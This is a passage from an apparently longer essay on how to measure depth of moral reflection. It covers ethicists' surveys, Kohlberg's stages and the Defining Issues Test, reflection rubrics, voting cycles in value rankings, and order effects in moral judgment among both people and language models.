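Nora's question produces a much larger gap than the trolley cases. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared survey responses from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. According to Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of the ethicists thought eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45% of the other philosophers and 19.6% of the other professors. The groups differed less in how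 they actually ate.

These three groups look like three levels of a scale, because opinion shifts steadily from one to the next. In a study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, teaching students about the ethics of eating meat shifted their opinions in the same direction.

The PhilPapers Survey shows that experts are far from agreement. Its percentages include everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it.

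| Question | Most common answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Eating animals | Meat and other animal products are permissible: 48% | Only the other products are: 26%; neither is: 18% |
| Trolley with a switch | Divert it: 63% | Don't: 13% |
| Footbridge | Don't push: 56% | Push: 22% |
| Early abortion | Permissible: 82% | Impermissible: 13% |
| Death penalty | Impermissible: 75% | Permissible: 18% |

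A predictor could still try to match these percentages, but on the meat question it couldn't tell from them what Nora herself would think. In the footbridge case, the 22% who would push is within the range Tinghög and colleagues found in the general public, which was 15% to 25% depending on the time allowed. The questions were not worded identically, but there is no sign that training changes opinion much on this case.

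### Selection or training

As with informed and uninformed voters, a gap between ethicists and other professors could come from differences that existed before any learning. Someone who is already troubled by slaughterhouses may be more likely to study ethics, and more likely to stay in the field. We can split the gap into two parts:

Gap = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*E*₀ − *L*)

*E*₁ is the share of ethicists who think eating meat is wrong, and *L* is the share among people without training in ethics. *E*₀ is the share of those same ethicists who would have thought so if they had gone into another profession. The difference *E*₁ − *E*₀ is the effect of training, and *E*₀ − *L* is the effect of selection.

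If *E*₁ is 60% and *L* is 20%, which are close to the survey's figures, the gap is 40 points. Training would account for 15 of those points and selection for 25 if *E*₀ were 45%, but training would account for all 40 if *E*₀ were 20%. Nobody can observe *E*₀, so the survey is compatible with both.

Comparing ethicists with other professors removes some differences, since both groups have advanced degrees and work at universities, but not differences in temperament. Horvath describes a 2011 study in which warmth, a partly inherited personality trait, predicted experts' views on free will, as it did laypeople's. If such a trait also makes people more likely to become philosophers, the profession's average view will differ from the public's even if philosophical training has no effect.

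Culture and schools of thought add to the problem. More than half of the PhilPapers respondents worked in the United States, and 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the dominant style in English-speaking departments. A student who trains under utilitarians may adopt their conclusions through years of argument, or because everyone around them takes those conclusions for granted. The Riverside students' views on meat varied with their teaching assistant, so a teacher may matter even when the reading is the same.

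Suppose researchers test extrapolation by training a predictor on laypeople and students, then scoring it on ethicists. The predictor could correctly predict what the people in its training data would think after twenty years of study and still score badly, because few ethicists started out like them. It could also score well by learning what kind of person becomes an ethicist, without learning anything about reflection.

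Longitudinal data would help separate the effects of selection and training. Researchers could question students before their first philosophy course and every year until some finished doctorates, also following those who dropped out and similar students who chose chemistry. If the future ethicists already opposed eating meat at eighteen, selection would explain most of the gap. If they started out like the chemists and diverged later, training would be the more likely cause, although students who choose ethics might have changed in that direction anyway.

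No study seems to have followed students' moral verdicts through a full philosophical training. The Riverside experiments come closest. They used random assignment, but tested the effect of only one article and one discussion. The PhilPapers Survey offers some evidence about people who have finished their training. Among philosophers who answered it in both 2009 and 2020, the balance of opinion moved by less than two points on most views. Eleven more years in the profession had little net effect, though individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions. Perhaps reflection changes people's views mostly early on, or perhaps people rarely abandon positions they have defended in print.

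### Who checks the experts?

School grade, one of the measures in the easy-to-hard experiments, avoids most of these problems. Nearly every third-grader becomes an eighth-grader, so eighth-graders are not a select group with unusual opinions. A chemist's authority rests on a record of being right that people outside chemistry can check, for example by mixing two liquids to see whether they turn blue as the chemist predicted.

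A moral expert has no record of verified answers because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, there is no generally accepted way to test whether a moral claim is true. Most of the methods philosophers favour rely on moral intuitions, which are themselves in question. Horvath notes that philosophers don't treat one another as authorities either. A chess amateur will usually defer to the grandmaster Judit Polgár about a move, but students don't defer to a famous philosopher about a thought experiment, and the philosopher would worry if the students disagreed.

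It is also hard to see how philosophers could have acquired better judgment. Chess players learn from thousands of positions with quick, reliable feedback, which Horvath thinks philosophical training lacks. Andow (2015) argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers do get enough feedback on their intuitions. But if that feedback comes from colleagues, it could teach philosophers to agree with each other whether or not they are right.

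Nobody can check the experts independently, so the choice of experts partly determines the answers, just as the choice of reading could in the courses on meat. Separate panels of animal ethicists, Catholic theologians and agricultural scientists might all have decades of relevant study and still reach quite different conclusions about eating bacon.

The best defence of using expert status as a measure of depth is that experts have at least met the standard arguments, whether or not their intuitions are better. An ethicist who works on animals and still eats pork has had to find some answer to the argument from suffering, which Nora had not even heard at lunch. That is a good reason to rank the ethicist's judgment of this question as deeper than Nora's first one, whichever of them is right.

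On this defence, though, exposure to arguments makes the judgment deep, and the job title is a rough sign of that exposure. Nora had encountered twelve arguments by the end of her month, yet she would still count as a layperson on a scale based on job titles. Researchers could instead ask everyone which standard arguments they know and can explain, then compare ethicists with laypeople who know the same ones. Any remaining gap would have to come from something else, such as selection, culture or experts' further thinking.

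## Rating the reasoning itself

Two ethicists with the same training may differ greatly in how carefully they defend their views on eating meat. Researchers could measure this difference by asking both to explain their judgments and grading the explanations. An explanation shows some of the reflection itself, while time, reading and training only make reflection likely. Psychologists and teachers have developed several ways to grade reasoning, some of them designed as ordered scales.

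### Kohlberg's six stages

The best-known scale comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In the most famous dilemma, Heinz can't afford the drug his dying wife needs and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg cared less about the boys' answers than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. The table applies the stages to Nora's question, using invented reasons.

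| Stage | What counts as a reason | For eating pork | Against eating pork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | My mother shouts if I leave any | My vegetarian aunt shouts if I eat any |
| 2 | Self-interest | It's tasty and cheap | It's bad for my heart |
| 3 | The expectations of people close to me | Refusing would hurt my grandmother | My friends would think me heartless |
| 4 | Law and social order | It's legal | My religion's law forbids it |
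| 5 | Terms that everyone could agree to | A fair society leaves diet to the individual | A fair society protects animals from needless pain |
| 6 | Universal principles | Only beings with duties have rights | Suffering counts equally, whoever feels it |

Kohlberg claimed that people move up one stage at a time and never go back, and that each stage is a better way of reasoning than the one below. Evidence that people move through the stages in this order is not evidence that the later stages are better, since children's shoe sizes also rise in a fixed order and larger sizes are no better.

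Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and Lieberman tested the order of the stages in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983). They followed 58 boys for 20 years, interviewing them every three or four years. Nobody skipped a stage, and scores fell from one interview to the next in around 5% of cases, few enough that scoring errors could explain them. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the results, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then falling, and Stage 4 growing steadily. Few participants reached Stage 5, and the later scoring manual has no Stage 6.

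The result is impressive, but the scoring system was not independent of the theory. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, recall that an unexpected dip in development once led to a proposal for an extra "Stage 4½". Kohlberg and his colleagues then rewrote the scoring manual to separate the form of an argument from its content, and said this removed the need for such a stage. The new manual may well have been better. But if researchers revise a scoring system partly because people seem to go backward, scores from the revised system are weaker evidence that people rarely do.

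Boom and colleagues tested whether other people could recognize Kohlberg's order of stages. They asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils to sort three sets of nine statements from simplistic to wise. Each set covered Stages 1 to 5 and the steps in between, and all its statements supported the same action, so participants couldn't sort them by verdict. On average, the university students reproduced Kohlberg's order up to Stage 4 and the pupils up to Stage 3, but neither group ordered the higher stages clearly. Individuals were much less consistent than the averages, and only two of the 749 gave the same ranking for all three sets.

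The less developed participants also lost track of the order at a lower stage. If this holds for depth of reflection, raters can rank only reasoning that is no deeper than their own. An extrapolation test needs its most reliable ratings at the top of the scale, where the fewest raters are qualified.

### Turning the stages into a score

Interviews take a long time to score, so in the 1970s the psychologist James Rest developed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test. Participants read six dilemmas and decide what the person in each should do. They then rate 12 questions for importance, such as whether "a community's laws are going to be upheld", and rank the top four. Each question represents a stage. The usual score, P, gives the four ranked questions 4, 3, 2 and 1 points:

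P = 100 × (points for Stage 5 and 6 questions) / (all points)

If someone ranks a Stage 4 question first, followed by questions from Stages 5, 3 and 6, the higher stages get 3 + 1 of the 10 points, or 40%. The final score combines all six dilemmas.

In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999), Rest, Narvaez and colleagues abandoned the idea that people climb Kohlberg's stages one at a time. They argue that people use several kinds of reasoning at once and gradually shift from one to another. They distinguish three kinds, based on personal interests (Stages 2 and 3), maintaining norms (Stage 4) and "postconventional" ideals (Stages 5 and 6). A score therefore describes the mixture a person tends to use and doesn't measure the depth of any single judgment.

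Scores rise with experiences that plausibly involve reflection. Rest and colleagues report an increase of 0.8 standard deviations over four years of college, and of 0.41 after courses in which people discussed dilemmas, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. Evidence for the order of the stages is mixed. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 tests using item response theory, found that the data fit the expected order well. *Stage structure in objective moral judgment* (Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, 2017) repeated an earlier study that had found a clear order, but found none among 234 adults. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but the 234 adults were more representative than the earlier study's sample, so the order may depend on who takes the test.

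### Do higher scores bring steadier verdicts?

Rest and colleagues examined more than 40,000 tests and found that people who strongly favoured one kind of reasoning answered "can't decide" less often and were more consistent from one dilemma to the next. This was true whether they favoured norms or postconventional ideals, so how settled people were in their views did not depend on a high score. We might expect it to if higher scores reflected deeper thought.

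People who leaned towards postconventional ideals but still relied heavily on norms were older and better educated, on average, than people firmly committed to norms, but they were less decisive and less consistent. Judgments in the middle of this scale might therefore be harder to predict than those at either end, even if depth itself did not make prediction harder.

High scorers reach different verdicts from low scorers. People committed to norms and people committed to postconventional ideals differed on public issues such as abortion and the rights of people accused of crimes. Across several dozen results, test scores typically correlated with political attitudes at between 0.40 and 0.65. These results meet the requirement that judgments change systematically from level to level, but they don't show whether reflection or politics explains the change.

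### Whose reasoning counts as advanced?

In 1982, the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that Kohlberg's theory was biased against women because it treated concern for particular people as less mature than impartial justice. Rest and colleagues reply that sex explains less than 0.5% of the variation in scores on the Defining Issues Test, and that education explains 250 times as much. This answers the charge that women score lower, but the theory may still rank caring reasons too low, whoever gives them. Suppose Nora gives up pork out of loyalty to a pig she raised as a child. She could think about that loyalty for years and still give a Stage 3 reason.

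Rest and colleagues partly concede the point by limiting the theory mainly to "macromorality", which concerns how a society organises cooperation among strangers. Such a scale could still rank judgments about banning factory farms, but it would be less suitable for judgments about what Nora owes her pig.

Other critics, including the anthropologist Richard Shweder, objected that the theory was culturally biased. Kohlberg had modelled Stage 6 on Rawls's philosophy, and interviewers rarely found Stage 5 or 6 reasoning in any country. Rest and colleagues responded by treating similarity between cultures as something to test, not assume. They also broadened the top category to include any view that rests on ideals people can share and criticise. Utilitarians, libertarians and communitarians now qualify, but Nietzsche doesn't, and neither do people who base morality on claims to know God's will.

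There is a case for this, since refusing to hear criticism looks like a failure to reflect. But if a theologian studied every objection for thirty years and still concluded that revelation settles the matter, their reasons would score below those of a first-year student who had just learned to talk about fairness. Taylor's contrast between shallow and deep characters has the same problem.

### Grading reflective writing

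Teachers face a similar problem when they grade students' reflective journals. *A four-category scheme for coding and assessing the level of reflection* (Kember, Mckay and colleagues, 2008) offers a four-level rubric and lets graders use intermediate levels. The rubric doesn't depend on a theory of morality, so it could apply to any subject. The examples are again invented.

| Level | What the writing shows | Nora's journal |
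|---|---|---|
| Habitual action | Little or no conscious thought | I had the bacon, as usual |
| Understanding | A grasp of ideas, without a link to personal experience | Rachels says pleasure doesn't justify suffering |
| Reflection | Ideas applied to personal experience | I have never asked where my bacon comes from |
| Critical reflection | A change in an underlying assumption | I assumed pigs didn't matter, and I was wrong |

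Graders seem able to use such levels fairly consistently. In tests of an earlier scheme, *Determining the level of reflective thinking* reports reasonable agreement among eight judges and acceptable reliability among four assessors. Most disagreements among the judges were about the significance of what a student had written, not the meaning of the categories. However, graders could agree because they are all rewarding fluent writing rather than reflection.

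The top level has a different problem. Faculty Focus' *Four Levels of Student Reflection* advises teachers not to expect critical reflection early or often, because even professionals don't change their beliefs every week. So Nora might not reach the top level after a month of arguments that left her verdict unchanged. Researchers using this rubric would find that the deepest reflection overturns people's assumptions, but only because the rubric defines it that way.

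### Voting on which value is wiser

Researchers could avoid writing a rubric by asking people to compare values directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a parent whose son won't do his homework. It turned the answers into "values", which are lists of what a person pays attention to when choosing.

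Participants then read three stories by GPT-4, each about someone moving from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

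For the parent's question, participants judged igniting a child's curiosity wiser than instilling discipline. They did not rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph is a partial order. This reflects their judgments more faithfully than a forced ranking would, but it gives an extrapolation test only short chains.

The votes also measure approval of a change more directly than they measure reflection. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by showing other participants a story about the reverse change. If majorities approved of both changes, the votes would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

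### How a ranking can hide a cycle

Like comparisons on several criteria, majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose 100 people rank three values for deciding what to serve at a family dinner.

| Voters | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Compassion | Tradition | Freedom |
| 30 | Tradition | Freedom | Compassion |
| 30 | Freedom | Compassion | Tradition |

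Compassion beats tradition by 70 votes to 30, and tradition beats freedom by the same margin. But freedom beats compassion by 60 to 40, so the votes are not transitive.

Researchers who went straight to a ranking model might not notice this. The Bradley–Terry model, a common choice for pairwise votes, gives each option a score. It has the same form as the Rasch model, but uses the difference between two options' scores instead of the difference between ability and difficulty. The scores that best fit these votes are about 0.13 for compassion, 0 for tradition and −0.13 for freedom.

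| Comparison | Actual votes | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion over tradition | 70% | 53% |
| Tradition over freedom | 70% | 53% |
| Compassion over freedom | 40% | 57% |

The model ranks compassion first and freedom last, although most voters think freedom is wiser than compassion. The scores alone look like a scale, so researchers can see the poor fit only by comparing them with the original votes.

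Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. It scores a value highly if that value beats other high-scoring values. It gives all three values the same score when applied to the majority verdicts in this example. If we add a fourth value that loses to compassion, the order becomes compassion, freedom, tradition, which differs from the Bradley–Terry order.

The team found only one small cycle in the real moral graph and ignored its arrows when combining the votes. Finding so few cycles is encouraging, but 100 arrows can cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values. Many of those pairs may not be worth comparing, but cycles had little chance to appear in so few comparisons. A researcher who wanted to use such votes as a scale of depth would need to collect many more comparisons among the same values and report every cycle.

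### Language models at the top of the scale

In 2023, *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* compared ChatGPT with undergraduates on a short version of the Defining Issues Test and judged its moral reasoning similar to theirs. More recent models score close to the top of Kohlberg's scale. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas and used other language models to assign a stage to more than 600 responses. Of these, 86% were rated Stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for people, and only 10% were rated Stage 4, where about half of people are.

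The models' average stage also varied little, staying between 5.28 and 5.61 on all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models repeat a learned style whatever the problem. People vary more. According to tutor2u, Kohlberg found that only about half of a person's thinking stayed at one stage regardless of the dilemma.

They also report that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions more typical of Stage 3 or 4. This mismatch is harder to interpret because reasons at any of Kohlberg's stages can support either choice. It might show that a model's stated reasons had no influence on its choice, or only that the researchers associated certain choices with certain stages.

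Models that used denser, more complex language tended to be rated at higher stages, with correlations of 0.61 for semantic density and 0.55 for complex syntax. This is the best evidence that style affects the ratings. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be circular, because developers train models to produce the kind of language that Kohlberg's top stages describe. As a partial check, they offer a coding model that had less of this training. But it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of a general-purpose model of similar size from the same family.

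If a model can produce top-stage language on demand, the stage of an explanation is poor evidence of how much reflection went into it. People can also learn this language in a philosophy course. In an extrapolation test, a predictor might then seem to predict deep judgments when it has only learned which opinions people express in that style.

### Building the answer into the measure

Rest and colleagues noticed that interview participants often echo the researcher's own theory. Kohlberg's participants sounded like Rawls, Gilligan's sounded like feminists, and another team's participants said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all. Researchers who choose what good reasoning sounds like may also be choosing which conclusions will look reflective.

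The psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues made this charge against Kohlberg's scale in 1983, arguing that Stages 4 and 5 really separated conservatives from radicals. Rest and colleagues reply that two traits can be correlated without being the same, like height and weight. They add that politics wouldn't explain why people between two kinds of reasoning are less decisive. This is a good answer to the claim that the test measures *only* politics.

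The way the test's developers improved it is more troubling. When Bebeau and other members of the team looked for a better scoring formula, one of their six criteria was how well scores correlated with support for civil liberties. They had theoretical reasons to expect that correlation, but nobody could then use the new scores to find out whether reflection makes people more supportive of civil liberties, because the developers had chosen the formula partly for that correlation.

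Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the verdict from affecting the grade. Boom and colleagues did this by having every statement in a set support the same action. For a question like Nora's, researchers could write pairs of equally careful arguments for and against eating meat, and keep only the raters or rubrics that gave both sides the same average grade. They could also grade whether people can state the strongest objection to their own view, which a theologian and a utilitarian can do equally well.

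Matched pairs would not reveal a bias towards one kind of reason. The Stage 6 reasons for and against eating pork would get the same grade, as would the two Stage 3 reasons, but Nora's loyalty to her pig would still rank below an abstract principle on either side.

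## How the order of cases and arguments changes judgments

Suppose Nora's group reads an essay against eating meat and then one defending it, while another group reads them in the opposite order. If the two groups mostly reach different conclusions, the amount of reflection has not determined their judgments, and there would be two sets of correct answers to predict for the same level of reflection.

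An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which people see the same cases or arguments. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an example in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a woman had an infection. After hearing her complaint, they put it at 67%. Those who then learned her history and examination findings, followed by her laboratory results, ended at 51%. Those who saw the laboratory results first ended at 59%, although both groups had the same information by then.

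### Two trolley cases in two orders

The best-known experiments on order effects in moral judgment compare philosophers with other people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of similar scenarios to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varied the order. One pair was the switch and footbridge cases. Others compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, or snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one. The table gives the share of people who rated diverting the trolley and pushing the stranger as morally equivalent.

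| Group | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger, whichever case they judge first. Those who judge the push first tend to rate diverting the trolley lower to match. Those who start with the switch case tend to approve of diverting the trolley, and many still disapprove of pushing. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, saw the same asymmetry across earlier research. Order seemed to change only judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only when an action they reject came immediately before. Their own experiment largely confirmed this.

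In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant rated two cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was the switch case, and the other was either the footbridge case or a version in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path.

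| | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of diverting the trolley | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated diverting and pushing the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated diverting and dropping the same | 46% | 70% |

The average rating of diverting the trolley therefore moved from mildly good to slightly worse than neutral. Ratings of the other two cases moved less, by 0.3 points for pushing and 0.5 for dropping.

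The instructions asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and these participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the rest. Reflection did change their judgments, since only 39% rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of those without the instructions. The extra thinking moved opinion in a consistent direction, as a scale of depth requires, but people who reflected still answered differently depending on which case came first, and there was no sign that reflection reduced this effect.

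Philosophical training didn't detectably reduce the effect either, and the study was large enough to detect even a small difference between philosophers and other academics. The effect was also no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the related theory, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion on it, or the 20% who claimed expertise. When the switch case came second, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% among ethics specialists and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The difference between those groups could be due to chance, and comparisons among philosophers were less sensitive because the groups were smaller.

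Horvath and Wiegmann write that later research has confirmed the 2012 findings. These results count against the expertise defence for this pair of cases, but a minute and a half is very little time for thought. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that some level of expertise would protect people from order effects. For example, they doubt that the order of the cases would change the verdicts of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem.

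### From cases to principles

At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, participants said whether they accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine is a standard reason for approving of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge case first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, influenced judgments in the same direction as the first pair, the figures were 70% and 28%, and even among ethicists with PhDs they were 62% and 29%.

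Schwitzgebel concludes that many philosophers let the order of the cases influence their verdicts, then chose a principle to justify them. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, objected that finding the principle behind one's judgments may be how ethical theory should proceed. Nora also does this in each round of revision. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way could still be true. But the philosophers' choice of principle depended heavily on the order of the cases, which they would not accept as a reason. When people adjust their principles to fit their judgments, an order effect in the judgments can carry over to the principles, and someone whose views fit together perfectly would have no way to notice it.

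But the effect on principles is less well established than the effect on cases. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the switch case first, and 62% after seeing it second. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the earlier result and could easily be due to chance. Unlike participants in the first study, those in the 2015 study answered questions about disease and nuclear accidents before they reached the principles, and half of them had instructions to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones without already knowing about such research, too few to confirm or rule out a 16-point effect.

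The order of cases might also have shaped the views of moral philosophers as a group. Most of them think it is permissible to divert a trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, even though the five are then saved only by the death of the one person on the loop. In a 2008 article, Mike Otsuka wondered whether they think so because they first met this case alongside the switch case. When he showed students the footbridge case first, followed by a new version of the loop, most of those willing to answer rejected diverting the trolley. This was an informal show of hands, and no second class saw the cases in the usual order for comparison. Schwitzgebel says that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the writers' views.

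### Learning from the first case

Some philosophers deny that order effects show anything wrong with people's judgments. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the usual argument from order effects relies on an ambiguous principle, that judgments are unreliable if they depend on order. On one reading of "depend on order", experiments support the claim that judgments do, but the principle is false. On the other, the experimental support is weak, and the principle would also discredit memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning, which all depend on order too.

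The trolley experiments have an ambiguity of this kind. Only people who rate the switch case second have already thought about the footbridge case when they answer. It might have made them notice that diverting the trolley also kills someone who was in no danger, and changing a judgment after noticing something relevant is not irrational.

To isolate the effect of sequence, researchers have to ask people for a judgment after they have seen everything. The physicians' final estimates meet this standard, as do the answers about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, where philosophers showed an order effect in 2012 but not in 2015. The ratings of the switch case do not, so they are weaker evidence of a pure order effect than they appear. Researchers could test whether order alone explains the difference in those ratings by letting participants return to the first case at the end and change their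 rating. If the two groups then agreed, the original difference would have come from what participants learned from the first case.

*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) gives a mathematical version of this defence. In its model, people follow the rules of probability but believe that two questions are correlated. Considering the first question then changes what they think about the second, so the order of the questions changes the answers.

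The same rules limit this defence. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that eating meat is wrong, which is odds of 1 to 1. One argument triples the odds and another divides them by three. If she hears them in that order, her belief goes from 50% to 75% and back to 50%. In the other order, it goes from 50% to 25% and back to 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same final belief for the same evidence in any order, even when the pieces of evidence are related, unless the order is itself evidence, as when a speaker opens with the argument they think strongest. An experimenter who chooses the order at random removes that information, though participants may not realise it.

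Another way to test whether people would stand by answers influenced by order is to tell them about the effect, as Aaron Maltais suggested in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Schwitzgebel thought that telling people could well reduce the effect, but might also increase it by making them try harder to be consistent with their first answer. He added that even if philosophers' answers became stable, they could still be wrong.

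### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the most influential account of how the order of arguments affects belief in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item. Belief runs from 0 to 1, and so does the strength of each argument, *s*:

After an argument for: new belief = old belief + β × *s* × (1 − old belief)

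After an argument against: new belief = old belief − α × *s* × old belief

β and α are the person's sensitivity to arguments for and against a claim, respectively, with 1 meaning full sensitivity. An argument for the claim raises belief by a fraction of the remaining distance to certainty, while an argument against it lowers belief by a fraction of its current level. This produces a contrast effect (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*), in which the more strongly someone believes a claim, the more an argument against it lowers that belief and the less an argument for it raises it.

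Suppose Nora starts at 0.5, is fully sensitive, and hears one argument on each side, both with a strength of 0.5.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 |

The last argument has the most influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. When the first argument has the most influence, they call it a primacy effect. An opposing argument lowers belief more when it comes second, because the supporting argument before it has raised belief and so there is more to lose.

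At full sensitivity, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, wherever the person starts. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Two opposing arguments with strengths of 0.2 each would produce a gap of only 0.04, so the model predicts the largest order effects for strong opposing arguments. If both arguments are on the same side, their order makes no difference. For example, two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 take Nora from 0.5 to 0.8 in either order.

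More arguments would not necessarily remove the effect of order. If Nora kept hearing new arguments of strength 0.5 from alternating sides, her starting belief would soon stop mattering, but her belief would end up swinging between about 0.33 and 0.67, depending on which side she had heard last.

The model also predicts when the first argument will dominate:

| Conflicting arguments | Belief reported after each one | Belief reported only at the end |
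|---|---|---|
| Few and simple | Last dominates | First dominates |
| Few and complex | Last dominates | Last dominates |
| Many | Shift towards the first | Shift towards the first |

People who report a belief only at the end of a short, simple series tend to form an early impression and adjust it too little in response to later items. If the items are complex, people have to process them one at a time, even when they report only at the end. In a long series, they become less sensitive to each new item. Asking for people's opinions more often, as in a deliberative poll with extra surveys, could therefore reverse an order effect.

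The physicians' estimates fit the model well. Laboratory results reduced their belief by about 35% when they came last (from 0.78 to 0.51) and about 34% when they came first (from 0.67 to 0.44). The history and examination raised belief by 33% of the remaining distance to certainty when they came first and 27% when they came last. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* favours a rival model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The rival model fitted judgments of guilt in fictional criminal cases better than two earlier models did.

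Other experiments broadly support Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the conflicting items were further apart. The effects persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues and learned the right answer after each attempt, but the order of the clues still affected their beliefs. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, by Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, found that order influenced experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones.

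*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that researchers disagree more about the direction of the order effect than about its existence. The experiments described here found effects in both directions. The physicians gave more weight to what they learned last, while people who saw the footbridge case first carried their disapproval over to the switch case. A researcher therefore can't correct for order by always giving less weight to whatever came last.

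### Order effects in language models

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not physically harming people. The team used six sets of scenarios, from most to least severe, and showed every pair in both orders. For each set, they checked whether a model's choices were transitive and so could form a ranking of the principles.

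Five models and six sets gave 30 comparisons between the two orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of them. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no such change in three of its six sets. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second-least bad.

The figure of 26 may somewhat overstate how erratic the models are. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and a reversal in one nearly tied pair is enough to change a ranking. Wasson and colleagues also took each answer from the model's first word, before it could reason. But they found that in eight of the 30 comparisons, order alone determined whether the choices formed a ranking at all.

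Averaging over the orders and sets hid the problem. The averaged rankings for four of the five models were transitive and nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For at least three of these models, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Averaging the judgments of people who had read Nora's essays in different orders might likewise produce a tidy reference judgment that describes neither group.

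Developers can train a model to be less sensitive to order, but this doesn't necessarily improve its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind had a small model argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model also judged which of its arguments were better, and they rewarded the winners in training. They counted a comparison as a tie unless the same argument won in both orders.

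| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
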